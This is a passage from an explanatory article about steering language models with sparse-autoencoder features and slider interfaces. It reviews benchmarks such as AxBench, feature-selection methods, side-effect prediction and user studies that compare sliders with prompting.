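Steering often has no visible effect at low strength because a model's choice of word depends on the gaps between the words' scores, called logits. Suppose the model is about to write "garden", which scores 4 points higher than "ship", and each unit of a nautical feature raises the score of "ship" by half a point. Every point of difference multiplies the odds by about 2.7. At a strength of 2, the gap is still 3 points, so "garden" is 20 times as likely as "ship" and the reader sees no change. At 8, the two words are equally likely. At 16, "ship" is 55 times as likely as "garden". The program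 applies the same steering at every token, so "ship" also starts to appear where "the" belongs.

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* shows this with a feature for hair. At low strength, the model continued "She saw" with text about a woman in the distance, exactly as it did without steering. At the best strength, it wrote about "a girl in the crowd, her hair a mess". At high strength, it repeated the word "hair" until the end of the text.

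Many models rescale activations to a standard size before each layer, so a stronger push also leaves a smaller share for everything else the activations represent. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen pushed one Qwen feature down by 1,000, the activations became 57% longer and pointed about 50 degrees away from their original direction.

The usable strength varies greatly between models, mostly because their activations differ in size. The table shows one feature from each of three models, at a strength that clearly changed the output. A text counts as intact if it repeats no five-word sequence and has a reasonably varied vocabulary.

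| Model | Average length of activations | Strength | Strength as share of length | Intact texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1,577 | +500 | 32% | 13% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 772 | −200 | 26% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35 | +10 | 29% | 83% |

The three pushes are similar relative to the length of the activations, which suggests using that length to scale sliders. But a developer can't work out a safe maximum from it and has to test each slider, because similar relative pushes left most texts intact in two models and ruined most of them in the third. The features and prompts also differed, so these results don't rank the models.

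The test also has to check for the right kind of damage. The usual checks for broken text look for very short outputs and the same word or character repeated many times in a row. They flagged none of the Qwen texts in the table, although seven out of eight were not intact, because the model was repeating whole phrases.

Some features work across a wider range of steering strengths than others. An ordinary feature often responds only to particular tokens, so turning it up throughout a text creates a state that the model would never reach by itself. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, trained dictionaries in which a fifth of the features are rewarded during training for having similar activations on neighbouring tokens. These features tend to follow topics instead of single words. In a steering test with 30 features, they took effect at lower strengths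 than ordinary features and kept working at higher ones. Ordinary features had no effect below a narrow "sweet spot" and broke down above it. For someone using a slider, a wide usable range may matter more than a high score at the best setting, since few people will find the best setting by hand.

### Prompting beats the slider

The largest early test of feature steering, *AxBench*, appeared in January 2025. For each concept, again a Neuronpedia label, the researchers gave Gemma 2 2B and 9B ten ordinary instructions and tried 14 strengths. They used five instructions to choose the best strength and the other five to score it. A language model then rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept (C), for how well it related to the instruction (I) and for fluency (F). The overall score is:

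score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F), or 0 if any rating is 0

Two later examples from *Steering LLMs?* show how the formula scores answers. With an alcohol feature turned up, Gemma correctly translated "good evening" into French and then warned against drinking too much. The answer got 2 for concept, 2 for instruction and 1 for fluency, which gives 3 / (0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5. With a China feature turned up, Gemma answered a question about places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, by recommending Beijing. This answer was clearly about China, but it got 0 for instruction and therefore 0 overall.

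Averaged over two layers of each model, prompting scored 0.894 and sparse autoencoder features scored 0.165. LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of extra weights, scored 0.615. Even a very simple steering method did better than the features, scoring 0.239. It subtracts the average activations of texts without the concept from those of texts with it, then adds the resulting direction to the model's activations. Compared concept by concept, prompting beat the features 94.5% of the time, with ties counted as half.

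*AxBench* acknowledges that poor labels explain part of this result. If a label is wrong, a feature that works well still scores 0, because the judge looks for the effect the label describes. That is a flaw in the test for research on sparse autoencoders, but it is close to the right test for sliders, because a user who reads the label and moves the slider depends on both the label and the feature.

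### Choosing features by what they do

Dana Arad, Aaron Mueller and Yonatan Belinkov replied in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* that the benchmark had steered with the wrong features. They distinguish input features, which detect something in the text, from output features, which change what the model writes. To tell them apart, a program takes the 20 tokens that a feature's direction should promote most. It then turns the feature up strongly on a neutral opening, "In my experience,", and looks at the highest-ranked of those tokens in the model's prediction. With p as that token's probability, r as its rank, and V as the size of the vocabulary:

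output score = (1 − r/V) · p after steering, minus the same quantity before

If steering raises a token's probability from near zero to 0.8 and makes it the most likely token, the score is about 0.8. The hair feature scored 0.81. A feature that is active on the word "primary" scored 0.000005. At low and medium strengths, "primary" never appeared in the output. At high strength, the model mostly repeated "school", as if it were continuing from "primary". The label correctly described the feature's input, but it would not help a user predict what the control does.

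Input features are mostly in a model's early layers and output features in its late ones, and few features are strongly both. Those few can mislead in a different way, by producing the word that usually follows their label. A feature whose most promoted token was "contact" made Gemma write about "lenses", and one for "mission" made it write "statement". Gur-Arieh and colleagues' output-based labels should catch many such cases, since they are based on the words a feature promotes.

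Removing features with low output scores improved the benchmark results for Gemma 2 9B:

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting (*AxBench*) | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA (*AxBench*) | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Features (*AxBench*) | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Features, new run, no selection | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Features, output score of at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| Features, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

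The near-tripling comes from comparing the last row with the original benchmark. The new run scored higher even without selection, perhaps because it used different instructions or because the judge's ratings vary. Compared with the new run without selection, selection improved the score by 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31. The selected rows leave out every concept whose feature failed the test, while the figures for prompting and LoRA cover all concepts. In a separate sample from all layers, even a threshold of 0.01 removed about 60% of features. A catalogue that applied this filter would have far fewer sliders, but they would work better. A user whose concept was missing would have to write a prompt instead.

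Clear labels help little in choosing features. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 dictionaries for three models. They scored each dictionary's labels by how well a model could predict activations from them, and used the *AxBench* method to measure how well each dictionary steered. The rank correlation between the two scores (Kendall's tau) was 0.298. This means that if you compare every possible pair of dictionaries, the one with better labels also steered better in roughly 65% of pairs, where chance would give 50%.

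Wang and colleagues then tried selecting features by turning up each one, measuring how much the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens changed, and favouring those with the largest change in either direction. This raised the average score on Gemma 2 2B from 0.133 to 0.328, compared with 0.233 for selection by output score. They tested several groups of features for each dictionary and kept the best, which may somewhat overstate the gain. A dictionary's gain had almost no relation to the quality of its labels (−0.07). The method finds features that affect the model's output, but someone still has to work out what each feature does.

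### Labels from human tags

In *Steering LLMs?* (May 2026), Mikkel Godsk Jørgensen and Lars Kai Hansen also labelled features by what activates them, but took the labels from tags that people had put on posts in 11 Stack Exchange forums, on subjects from cooking to law. They considered only tags with at least 50 posts and features with a minimum output score, and kept the 50 best matches. They then clamped each feature at 20 strengths on 20 instructions and chose the best strength for each feature.

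On several forums, steering scored close to *AxBench*'s LoRA baseline, which reached about 0.6 on the same model. Prompting still scored higher than steering. Its score also improved, possibly because the model interpreted one-word tags more accurately than Neuronpedia's longer labels.

The ratings for concept alone are more encouraging for anyone naming sliders, because features came close to prompting on them. Most of the remaining gap came from fluency and from following the instruction. The features largely produced the concepts in their tags, but made the rest of the answer somewhat worse. Removing the output score from the selection made only a modest difference. Labels based on input can therefore predict effects well, at least for a short list of features that closely match a well-known topic. This is consistent with the "primary" example, because that feature responds to a single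 word, while these track a subject over a whole post.

Topics such as dinosaurs and alcohol are also easier to tag and recognise than a wistful tone, so the result is weak evidence about sliders for style. Jørgensen and Hansen could not steer Llama 3.1 8B well with the same approach, and describe feature steering in general as "controlled damage" to the model.

Even a correctly tagged feature can have effects a user doesn't expect. With a feature tagged "spain" turned up, the model answered a request for a code example by writing the code comment in Spanish. The judge gave this 0 for concept, which seems harsh, but a user who wanted a mention of Spain would not have expected the language to change. A feature for ornithology, applied to a request for the history of Walt Disney, produced a biography of a small, plain bird.

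### One slider, two voices

Most checks of a label test one feature at one strength. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (May 2026) argue that this covers a single cell of a grid whose columns are strengths and whose rows are one feature alone, several features together, and random directions. They filled in such grids for small Qwen and Gemma models and repeated parts of the work on Llama 3.1 8B.

One Qwen feature was most active on disclaimers in which the model says it has no thoughts or feelings. The researchers asked the model eight questions about its identity, such as whether it was sentient, 12 times each at every strength, and counted the answers that contained a disclaimer:

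| Strength | −1,000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3% | 73% | 88% | 34% | 0% |

Disclaimers became rarer whether the feature was turned up or down, although its label implied that turning it up would keep them common or make them more so. At +500 the model answered in the voice of a philosopher, telling one questioner that it was "deep in contemplation and introspection". Most of these answers were the repetitive ones described earlier, and only a minority were fully coherent.

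The same thing happened more cleanly in Gemma. Turning down a feature for AI disclaimers to −200 reduced them from 97% of answers to 61%, much as the label would suggest. But the share of answers written as "we" also rose from 6% to 100%, while the text stayed as varied as the model's normal writing. A person who moved that slider to remove disclaimers would have no warning of the change in voice.

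Other features behave as a user would hope. With a feature for humans creating art, the share of answers containing philosophical vocabulary rose from 0% at −1,000 to 50% with no steering and 99% at +500. It fell only slightly at higher strengths. It is unclear how common the switches are. A search of the 50 Qwen features most closely tied to the model's philosophical vocabulary found no other convincing case, but the strengths that changed that model's voice also tended to damage the text, so the search had little chance of finding one.

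### Several sliders at once

People who have sliders will move more than one at a time. Lee combined features for historical analysis, baking and ships, and got a sentence about shipwrecks, cake decorations and "the more sophisticated craft of sailing and vanilla". All three qualities appeared in the result, but little of the original remained.

In the Qwen grid, turning down any one of three features (philosophy of mind, AI disclaimers and wonder) to −500 left recipes and instructions for changing a tyre intact. Turning down all three together kept a recipe's layout but replaced much of its content with meaningless codes, under a heading that misspelled "tomato". This is partly because the combined push is larger. Three directions of length one with those small overlaps add up to a length of 1.91, so three sliders at −500 move the activations by about 955, compared with 500 for one slider.

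The size of the distortion doesn't fully explain the effect. Strict placeholder codes appeared in 7 of 72 texts when the three features were turned down, but in only 6 of 2,400 when random directions distorted the activations about as much. The researchers also turned down five other sets of three features, matched for size and overlap. None of those 360 texts had the codes, though many were damaged in other ways. Each of the three sliders would have passed a test on its own. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen think the model can draw on the other two features when one is missing, but not when all three are.

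Using several features for one concept doesn't reliably strengthen a weak slider. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that on three tasks, none of the tested methods improved consistently as more of their top-ranked features were added. Beyond a certain number, features with little effect or the wrong effect began to outweigh the useful ones.

### Predicting side effects in advance

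Testing every feature at every strength takes a lot of compute, so it would help to predict which features are likely to cause side effects. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, tried to do this for 300 features in each of four models.

Duan measured two things. *Stability* is how consistently a feature changes the scores of possible next tokens from one text to another, where 1 means the same pattern of change every time. *Collateral* is the number of features in a later layer that change by more than 0.05, divided by the size of the effect on the output. For a small push of strength α along a feature's direction d, the change in a later feature j is roughly:

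change in j ≈ α · (g_j · d)

where g_j describes how sensitive feature j is to a push in each direction. This is interference again, passed on through the layers. With α at 1, a later feature whose g_j · d is 0.3 changes by 0.3 and counts as collateral, while one at 0.02 doesn't.

The predictions used only what a program can calculate without steering, such as how close a feature's direction is to its nearest neighbours, which features tend to be active with it, and how strongly it affects the vocabulary. The rank correlation between the predicted and measured number of later features disturbed was 0.56 for GPT-2 Small, 0.61 for Pythia 70M, 0.38 for Gemma 2 2B and 0.63 for Llama 3.1 8B. The most informative input was closeness to neighbours in GPT-2 and the effect on the vocabulary in Llama, so a developer would have to refit the predictor for each model.

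Duan then used the predictions to sort new features into clean and messy groups of 25 to 32, and steered with them on fresh texts:

| Model | Stability, clean | Stability, messy | Collateral, clean | Collateral, messy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.610 | 0.538 | 3.49 | 4.01 |
| Pythia 70M | 0.879 | 0.803 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.174 | 0.214 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.21 | 0.28 |

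The differences in stability and collateral were both statistically significant for GPT-2, but only stability was for Pythia, and only collateral for Gemma and Llama. Llama's reduction in collateral of about a quarter would be worth having, since the calculation takes little compute. But stability was only about 0.2 in the two larger models, even for the clean group. The same push changed the likely next words in quite different ways depending on the text, and a label of a few words could not describe that variation.

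Duan applied these pushes only to the last token of each text, at a strength of 1, which is far weaker than in the steering grids. In GPT-2, the advantage in collateral shrank at a strength of 2. The method can help a developer decide which features to test first, but it can't replace testing at the strengths people will use.

### What the name on a slider can promise

If a feature is well chosen, users can expect that moving its slider will bring in more of the named quality, within a range of strengths tested on that model. This is most reliable for concrete topics. Users can't be sure that the rest of the text will stay the same, or that the slider will work as well after other sliders have been moved.

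Keeping even the limited promise requires a lot of testing. The procedure in *Steering LLMs?* uses 20 strengths and 20 instructions, so it needs 400 texts per feature. That is feasible for a panel of 200 sliders (80,000 texts) but hard to justify for a dictionary of a million features (400 million texts) when most would fail. A tool could let users search and highlight with the whole dictionary but offer sliders only for features that have passed the test.

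The same texts could set each slider's range, from the weakest strength with a visible effect to the strongest that leaves the writing intact. They could also suggest a more accurate label, such as renaming Gemma's disclaimer feature "fewer AI disclaimers, more 'we'", which describes what a person would see when they moved the slider.

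## What people achieve with sliders compared with prompts

Anyone who can drag a slider called "formality" can also type "make this more formal". Prompting won easily on *AxBench*, but the concepts in that test came from a list, so nobody had to think of them. A person revising a letter has to notice that something is wrong, find words for it, and read the next draft to see whether they worked. A slider that made this easier could be worth having even if the final text were no better. Several research groups have now observed people using sliders.

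### How DimSteer makes its sliders

*DimSteer* (Mallavarapu and Gu, 2026) compares prompting with a writing tool that proposes new sliders for every request. The tool first has a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, write 30 different drafts. It averages each draft's activations at one layer, so that each draft becomes a point in latent space. It then uses principal component analysis to find the directions along which these points vary most.

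Suppose four drafts vary along two dimensions and, after subtracting the average, lie at (4, 0), (−4, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). Their squared distances from the centre add up to 34, with 32 from the first dimension and 2 from the second. The first dimension is therefore the main axis, accounting for 32/34, or 94%, of the variation.

The program keeps up to three axes. To name each one, it sorts the 30 drafts along the axis and gives examples from both ends to a second language model, Llama 3 8B. That model returns a label of one or two words and indicates which end has more of the quality, so that dragging the slider to the right always adds it. A crude rule removes duplicates by treating any two labels that share four letters in a row as the same. This merges "Vivid" with "Vividness", but it would also merge "Vividness" with "Directness", because both end in "ness".

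The writer sees one to three sliders beside the draft. Each has a label and shows how much variation it accounts for, with sample text from either end. Dragging a slider adds its direction to the activations while the model rewrites the whole draft. A comparison view marks the words that changed, and a reset button returns the slider to zero. If no slider fits, the writer can type the name of the quality they want, and the program builds a new slider from the difference between activations for text with and without it.

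The program makes these axes for a single request instead of taking them from a large dictionary of features. Users therefore don't have to search through a million entries, but they can't save a favourite and expect it to work the same way next time. A short panel also leaves out much of what people want. In an earlier test of the method, eight people described 245 sliders they wanted for 20 prompts. About 73% of the top two axes matched something people had asked for, but on average the two covered only 44% of the qualities requested for a prompt, out of a maximum of 52% possible with two axes.

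### Sixteen people revise the same texts both ways

In the main study, 16 people revised five short texts with each interface, half starting with prompts and half with sliders. Four texts were the same for everyone (descriptions of a night market and a thunderstorm, and two workplace messages), and each participant chose the fifth. They worked on each text until they were satisfied. Both interfaces used the same model and comparison view. Mallavarapu and Gu told participants to rely on the sliders during the slider tasks, although the full tool also accepts typed instructions.

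| | Prompts | Sliders |
|---|---|---|
| Mental demand (median, out of 7) | 5 | 2 |
| Effort (median, out of 7) | 6 | 2 |
| Frustration (median, out of 7) | 5 | 2 |
| Perceived success (median, out of 7) | 6 | 6 |
| Average time per task | 5.7 minutes | 3.2 minutes |
| Revisions per task (median) | 3.5 | 4.5 |

All 16 participants found the sliders less mentally demanding and less frustrating than prompts. They made more revisions with the sliders but spent less time on each, roughly 43 seconds per slider change versus 98 per prompt. The system took about 15 seconds to rewrite a text after a slider moved, so waiting may have taken up to a third of those 43 seconds.

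Tasks took 5.3 to 6.2 minutes with prompts and 3.0 to 3.5 minutes with sliders. These ranges are surprisingly narrow for people who could stop whenever they liked, which is a good reason to repeat the study.

Equal perceived success doesn't show that the texts were equally good, because nobody rated them blind. People may also have stopped sooner with the sliders because there was less they could change. A slider at the end of its range adds a vector 1.5 times as long as the activations, according to the published formula. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found that a vector about a third of that length ruined most of a small Qwen model's texts, though their model and method were different. Mallavarapu and Gu set the range by reading sample outputs for fluency. Independent ratings of the finished texts would have been a useful check.

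Participants rated the labels' accuracy at a median of 5 out of 7. They were less sure that the sliders changed only what the labels described. Those ratings ranged from 3 to 7, with a median of 4.5, and were not reliably above neutral. This fits the side effects that researchers have measured in tests without users.

Fourteen of the 16 participants said the sliders took less effort, but only nine felt more in control with them than with prompts; the other seven felt the reverse. When Mallavarapu and Gu asked which interface they would rather use for their own writing, participants split evenly, with eight choosing each.

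All the participants had written prompts before, 13 used AI writing tools daily, and 15 were under 35. Beginners might gain more from sliders because they find prompting harder, or less because they are slower to notice when a slider doesn't work as intended. The model was also small, and a larger one would probably follow written instructions better, which would narrow the gap in effort.

### Would people have asked for the same changes?

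The case for sliders depends heavily on people recognizing changes they want but would not have thought of themselves. All 16 participants agreed that the sliders offered qualities they wanted to adjust. Fifteen said they would not have thought to ask for the same changes in a prompt, and one was neutral.

Participants said what they wanted to change before they saw the sliders, and some of their answers support the idea that sliders help with changes people struggle to describe. One person who wanted the storm to feel more intense and uncomfortable liked a slider called "Dissonance" and said, "I couldn't think of how to describe it". Other examples are weaker evidence because the participants had already described the change in words that would have worked in a prompt. One wanted a message to be "more straight to the point" and chose "Directness", and another wanted "more seriousness" and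 chose "Formality". The study reports only examples, not how often the sliders matched what people had said beforehand.

A smaller comparison gives another reason for caution. For each of the four shared tasks, eight new participants looked at two sets of slider names without knowing where either came from. One set came from DimSteer and the other from GPT-5.6 Luna, a commercial chat model that received only the task and a request for three useful controls.

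| Task | DimSteer | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Night market | Vivid, Sensational, Atmosphere | Immersiveness, Sensory Intensity, Pacing |
| Thunderstorm | Vividness, Sensory, Dissonance | Dramatic Contrast, Sensory Detail, Atmospheric Tension |
| Project launch | Formality, Enthusiasm, Tone | Warmth, Enthusiasm, Formality |
| Production crash | Urgency, Formality, Directness | Directness, Reassurance, Urgency |

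People preferred DimSteer's set of names to the chat model's in 21 of 32 choices. When people judged the names one at a time, they found them about equally useful, selecting DimSteer's 81% of the time and the chat model's 84%. DimSteer's names were more often ones that people found useful but would not have thought of, in 28 of 96 judgements compared with 16 for the chat model's.

However, the new participants believed they would have thought of DimSteer's names themselves in 50 of 96 judgements, whereas participants in the main study almost unanimously denied this about the same names. The results may differ partly because the new participants saw no sliders in action and the questions were worded differently. Still, people are probably poor at judging what they would have thought of, especially once they have seen the answer.

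These results also suggest a much simpler design, a prompt box with a few suggested changes underneath. It would let people recognise a change they want, and the system wouldn't need access to activations. The prompt-only interface had no suggestions, so the study can't separate the benefit of the sliders from the benefit of the ideas that came with them. Mallavarapu and Gu acknowledge this and propose testing the same sliders with names from different sources.

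Image tools have the same problem. According to Adobe Research, people can't think up useful sliders unless they deeply understand what a model can vary. *SliderSpace* (Gandikota, Wu and colleagues, 2025) addresses this much as DimSteer does, by automatically breaking down an image model's abilities into sliders.

### Sliders for personal preferences

In *Steerable Chatbots*, Bo, Xu and colleagues (2025) checked whether people got what they wanted from a chatbot by first asking 14 participants to rate their own preferences from 1 to 10, for example between budget and luxury. The participants then planned gifts, holidays, restaurant visits and meals, using a different interface for each task. One interface had only a prompt box, and the other three also steered the model, Gemma 2 9B, along a direction for the relevant preference.

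In the first of these, people set the strength with a slider from −100 to 100. In the second, they compared pairs of answers and the program worked out a setting. For example, if the answers used −50 and 50 and a person slightly preferred the one at 50, the program replaced −50 with the midpoint, 0, and generated a new pair. The third adjusted the setting in the background whenever a message expressed dissatisfaction, such as a complaint that the gifts were too expensive.

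To measure the preference in each answer, Bo and colleagues compared its embedding with those of Yelp reviews:

effect = cos(e, e₊) − cos(e, e₋)

Here e is the embedding of the answer, and e₊ and e₋ are the average embeddings of two sets of reviews, for example those of expensive and cheap places. An answer with a similarity of 0.7 to e₊ and 0.5 to e₋ scores 0.2, so it leans towards luxury.

| Interface | Correlation of answers with the steering setting | Correlation of answers with the person's own preference |
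|---|---|---|
| Prompts only | – | 0.11 |
| Slider | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| Comparing pairs | 0.04 | 0.59 |
| Learning from messages | 0.40 | 0.26 |

The slider did better than prompts alone, but comparing pairs did best, and it is unclear why. The settings from those comparisons had almost no relation to the answers people received. In one case, the comparisons led to a strong budget setting for someone who wanted luxury, who then kept asking for things like "reputable or designer options" until the chatbot complied. At least some of the match between answers and preferences therefore came from what people typed, despite the steering.

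These correlations pool several answers from each of the 14 people, so they are less certain than they look. Bo and colleagues describe the prompt-only chatbot as a relatively weak baseline, because it gave people no help expressing a preference. A chatbot that began by asking "What's your budget?" would have been a stronger baseline.

Participants' ratings showed no significant difference between prompting and any of the steered interfaces in satisfaction, sense of control or willingness to use the chatbot again, but participants expected the steered ones to remember their preferences better. Six people were most willing to reuse the slider, five the background learning and three the paired comparisons. Some wanted to set their preferences themselves, while others preferred to let the system adapt. One participant disliked the numbers because a person and a chatbot may understand a preference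 differently. Comparing two answers avoids that problem, as comparing pictures does in Midjourney's Style Creator.

### A dashboard of the model's assumptions

Controls can also show users what a model has inferred about them. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents TalkTuner, a chatbot with a panel that displays the model's estimate of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. Simple classifiers produce these estimates from the model's activations. Users can correct an estimate by pinning it, for example to 100% male, and the chatbot then rewrites its answer.

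Nineteen people used TalkTuner to get advice on a party outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. They strongly wanted to see the dashboard (6.11 out of 7) and to use its controls (6.00), and were significantly more willing to use the chatbot with the dashboard than without it. Five volunteered that they preferred the controls to writing prompts. One of them didn't want to type "a super long prompt with all my information over and over again". Chen and colleagues did not measure whether people got better advice.

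Participants also used the controls to run small experiments. One asked for a ten-day itinerary in the Maldives, then set socioeconomic status to low, and the chatbot cut the trip to eight days. Three people received longer or more detailed answers after setting gender to male. Nearly half of the participants found biased behaviour. They could have done this with prompts by claiming to be someone else, but the controls made it quick to change one assumption and compare the answers.

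The estimates were right 78% of the time after six turns of conversation. Averaged over all turns, accuracy was 70.4% for men and 58.6% for women. Six participants said it could be uncomfortable to see the chatbot's estimate of them, particularly when it was wrong, and one said a poor person might not enjoy setting their own status to "low". Most participants were students or researchers from science or technology backgrounds, so others might react differently. A slider for the tone of a letter avoids most of this discomfort because it describes the text rather than the user.

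### How many sliders people can manage

Lee's judgement that people struggle to navigate more than three or four dimensions now has some experimental support. In *GANSlider*, Dang, Mecke and Buschek (2022) asked 138 people to match a target picture of a face by moving 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 8 or 10 unlabelled sliders. The sliders controlled StyleGAN2, an older type of image generator, along axes found by principal component analysis.

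Each extra slider increased the number of actions by an estimated 19%. If that rate compounds, ten sliders take nearly five times as many actions as one. People also switched between sliders 27% more often with each extra slider. With more sliders, they matched the face less accurately and found the task more demanding and frustrating. Dang and colleagues recommend showing at most three to five sliders at once.

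The number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of sliders. With five positions on each, three sliders have 125 combinations and ten have nearly 9.8 million. People cope by changing one slider at a time, but this stops working well when moving one slider alters what another seems to do.

Named sliders would probably be easier to manage. Of the 78 people who suggested improvements, 35% asked for labels, the most common request. But participants could always compare their progress with the target face, which stayed on the screen. A writer has no finished paragraph to compare with, and a page of text takes much longer to take in than a face. Three to five sliders is a sensible starting point for a writing tool, but nobody has yet established the limit for text.

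A single slider can also be confusing if its steps are uneven. Wang, Niinuma and colleagues (2026) note in *SemanticSlider3D* that an image slider may produce small changes over several positions and then a sudden jump. Their tool for editing 3D objects adapts each slider's range to the object and spaces its positions so that equal movements produce roughly equal visible changes. All five assessors preferred its results to those of a simpler method, and it helped with design decisions in an exploratory study with six people. Three of the tool's four creators previously worked on AdaptiveSliders (2025), an image editor that Mallavarapu and Gu describe as aligning sliders with users.

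The same approach could help with text, where steering often does nothing at low strength and then dominates the text as the strength increases. A program could generate drafts at 20 strengths, measure how much each draft differs from the previous one, and place the slider's stops so that each step changes the text by a similar amount.

### Painting with features

None of the user studies above tested features from a sparse autoencoder. Paint With Ember, a tool described in Goodfire's *Painting with concepts using diffusion model latents*, does use them, with a brush instead of a slider. The image generator, SDXL-Turbo, divides a picture into a grid of 16 by 16 patches, and a sparse autoencoder with 10,240 features describes what each patch contains. A user picks a concept such as "galloping horse" and paints it where they want it, and can then drag it elsewhere or erase it.

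A picture has hundreds of active features, far too many to paint with individually. The program therefore groups them with non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates one large table as the product of two smaller ones:

V ≈ W H

V lists the strength of every feature in each of the 256 patches. W lists how much of each group a patch contains, and H lists the features that make up each group. None of the numbers can be negative, so groups can only add to a picture. Suppose a "dog" group has 3 units of a fur feature and 1 unit of an ear feature. A patch with 2 units of "dog" then gets 6 units of fur and 2 of ears. Painting changes W, and adjusting the mix of features in "dog" changes H.

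Goodfire found that three to eight groups of features usually worked best for a picture, which is close to the number of sliders people can handle. Groups can also produce things that single features can't. No feature in the dictionary represented a whole cat's head, but a blend of several produced one. Painting with only the strongest of them produced a strange creature. Some single features still work well with a brush. For example, painting a "fighting" feature between two animals makes them face each other and bare their teeth.

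The brush also lets people choose where a change happens, whereas DimSteer's sliders rewrite the whole draft. A writing tool could offer similar control by letting people select a paragraph before they move a slider.

It is not known whether people get better pictures by painting concepts than by prompting. Goodfire mentions user testing only in a footnote, which explains why the public version uses text prompts just for style. Goodfire says that prompts and painted concepts interacted in unintuitive ways, especially when they conflicted, and that people enjoyed the tool more when prompts were limited to style. It doesn't report how many people took part, what tasks they did or any comparison with prompting.

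### Recognising what you want and saying it

The argument for sliders is that people often can't say what they want until they see it. Even when they can, it is hard to express degree in words. Someone who asks for a "slightly warmer" letter and finds it too warm has to try again with "a bit less warm than that", whereas with a slider they can move it slightly to the left.

The argument for prompts is that a panel contains only the sliders a person or program put there. A user can't use a slider to move the apology to the second paragraph and leave out the remark about Dad. People who preferred prompts in DimSteer's study made this point. One wrote, "I have the freedom to explain what exactly I want." Five of the 16 also created their own slider, so even for style the panel didn't always contain what they needed.

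The evidence so far supports both arguments, for different kinds of revision. Sliders reduce effort when the user wants more or less of a quality that is already on the screen. Language is better for changes to facts or structure, and for requests too specific for anyone to have predicted. Participants split evenly over which interface they would use for their own writing, which is about what one would expect if most writing involves both kinds of revision. But the split is a poor measure of the value of sliders, because the study made people choose between two tools they would normally have together, and several participants asked to have both.

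### Sliders made from sentences

*From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that turns parts of a prompt into controls. When a user asks for a funny blog post in 3 paragraphs that compares the price and hardware of two phones and includes a table, the program turns "funny" into a slider, "3 paragraphs" into a number with up and down buttons, "price and hardware" into a menu, and the table into an on-off switch. The user can also select any other phrase and turn it into a control.

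Users label each slider in their own words, which solves the naming problem. The tool adjusts the probabilities of the next token while the model writes, so it needs no dictionary or directions prepared in advance. In a study, 12 participants matched target preferences more precisely with the tool than with prompts alone, and found it more controllable and transparent. But the tasks set the targets in advance, so the study doesn't test whether the tool helps people discover what they want. To find out, a study could test the tool's suggestions of preferences to add to a prompt.

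Image editors are also starting to combine prompts with adjustable controls. *SliderEdit* (2025) gives each instruction in a typed request its own strength slider. Someone who asks for a smile and grey hair can then reduce the smile without changing the hair. The model is trained to suppress one instruction at a time by matching its output for the full request to its output with that instruction removed. *From Semantic Editing Intentions to Persistent Parametric Controls for AI-Assisted Image Editing* (2026) turns written intentions into controls that stay available, which would address one of DimSteer's limits.

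Goodfire found that combining sliders and prompts can cause problems when the two conflict. In Bo and colleagues' study, typing was useful because it could override a bad setting. A sensible rule for a writing tool would be to give typed instructions priority and move the slider to match, so that the panel always reflects the text on the screen.

### Previews, comparisons and undo

No control will do only what its label says, so an interface has to make mistakes easy to notice and reverse. Previews help before a user acts. In half of the face-matching study's tasks, five small pictures along each slider showed what different positions would produce. Each extra slider increased the number of actions by about 7% with these previews, compared with 19% without them, and people overshot the right position less often. They were no faster or more accurate, perhaps because the pictures took time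 to study and up to 2.5 seconds to update. Of the 51 people who commented on the two designs, 37% preferred the previews and 8% preferred plain sliders.

DimSteer's sample texts do a similar job, but show only the two ends of a slider. They help most when a label is vague, such as "Tone", because a sentence from each end would make the slider's purpose much clearer.

A before-and-after view helps people find the side effects of a change. Thirteen of the 16 participants used DimSteer's comparison view with the sliders, and nine kept it open throughout. Eleven used it with prompts too, so it is worth including with either kind of control. It would have made the change from "This research" to "Her research" in Lee's nautical sentence hard to miss. Zhang and colleagues also highlight the words that a control influenced when the user points at that control. When several sliders are in use, this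 is more helpful than a list of everything that changed.

Undo makes it safe to try a slider whose effect is uncertain. In the face-matching study, 17% of the people who suggested improvements wanted extra controls such as a reset or undo button, or a way to save their progress. DimSteer keeps earlier versions, so users can return to a previous setting immediately. Nobody has measured how much undo or comparison views help on their own, but they take little work to build and help with many kinds of mistake.

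Sliders can't make up for a slow response. With a 15-second wait, moving a slider is like submitting a form. A program could prepare some of the drafts in advance. With three sliders and five positions on each, 13 drafts would cover the starting point and every move of a single slider. The user could then drag any one slider and see the text change immediately, and would wait only when moving more than one.

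## Answering users in plain language instead of showing them a catalogue

Even with only three sliders, users have to read three labels and guess what each one will do. An interface could hide the features instead. Someone whose chatbot answered an English question in Russian could ask why and get a one-sentence explanation based on the model's activations. Someone whose letter sounds stiff could ask for more warmth, and an assistant could find and adjust suitable features out of sight. Answering the question requires a way to turn activations into words, and changing the letter requires a program that chooses features well.

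### Asking a model what its own feature means

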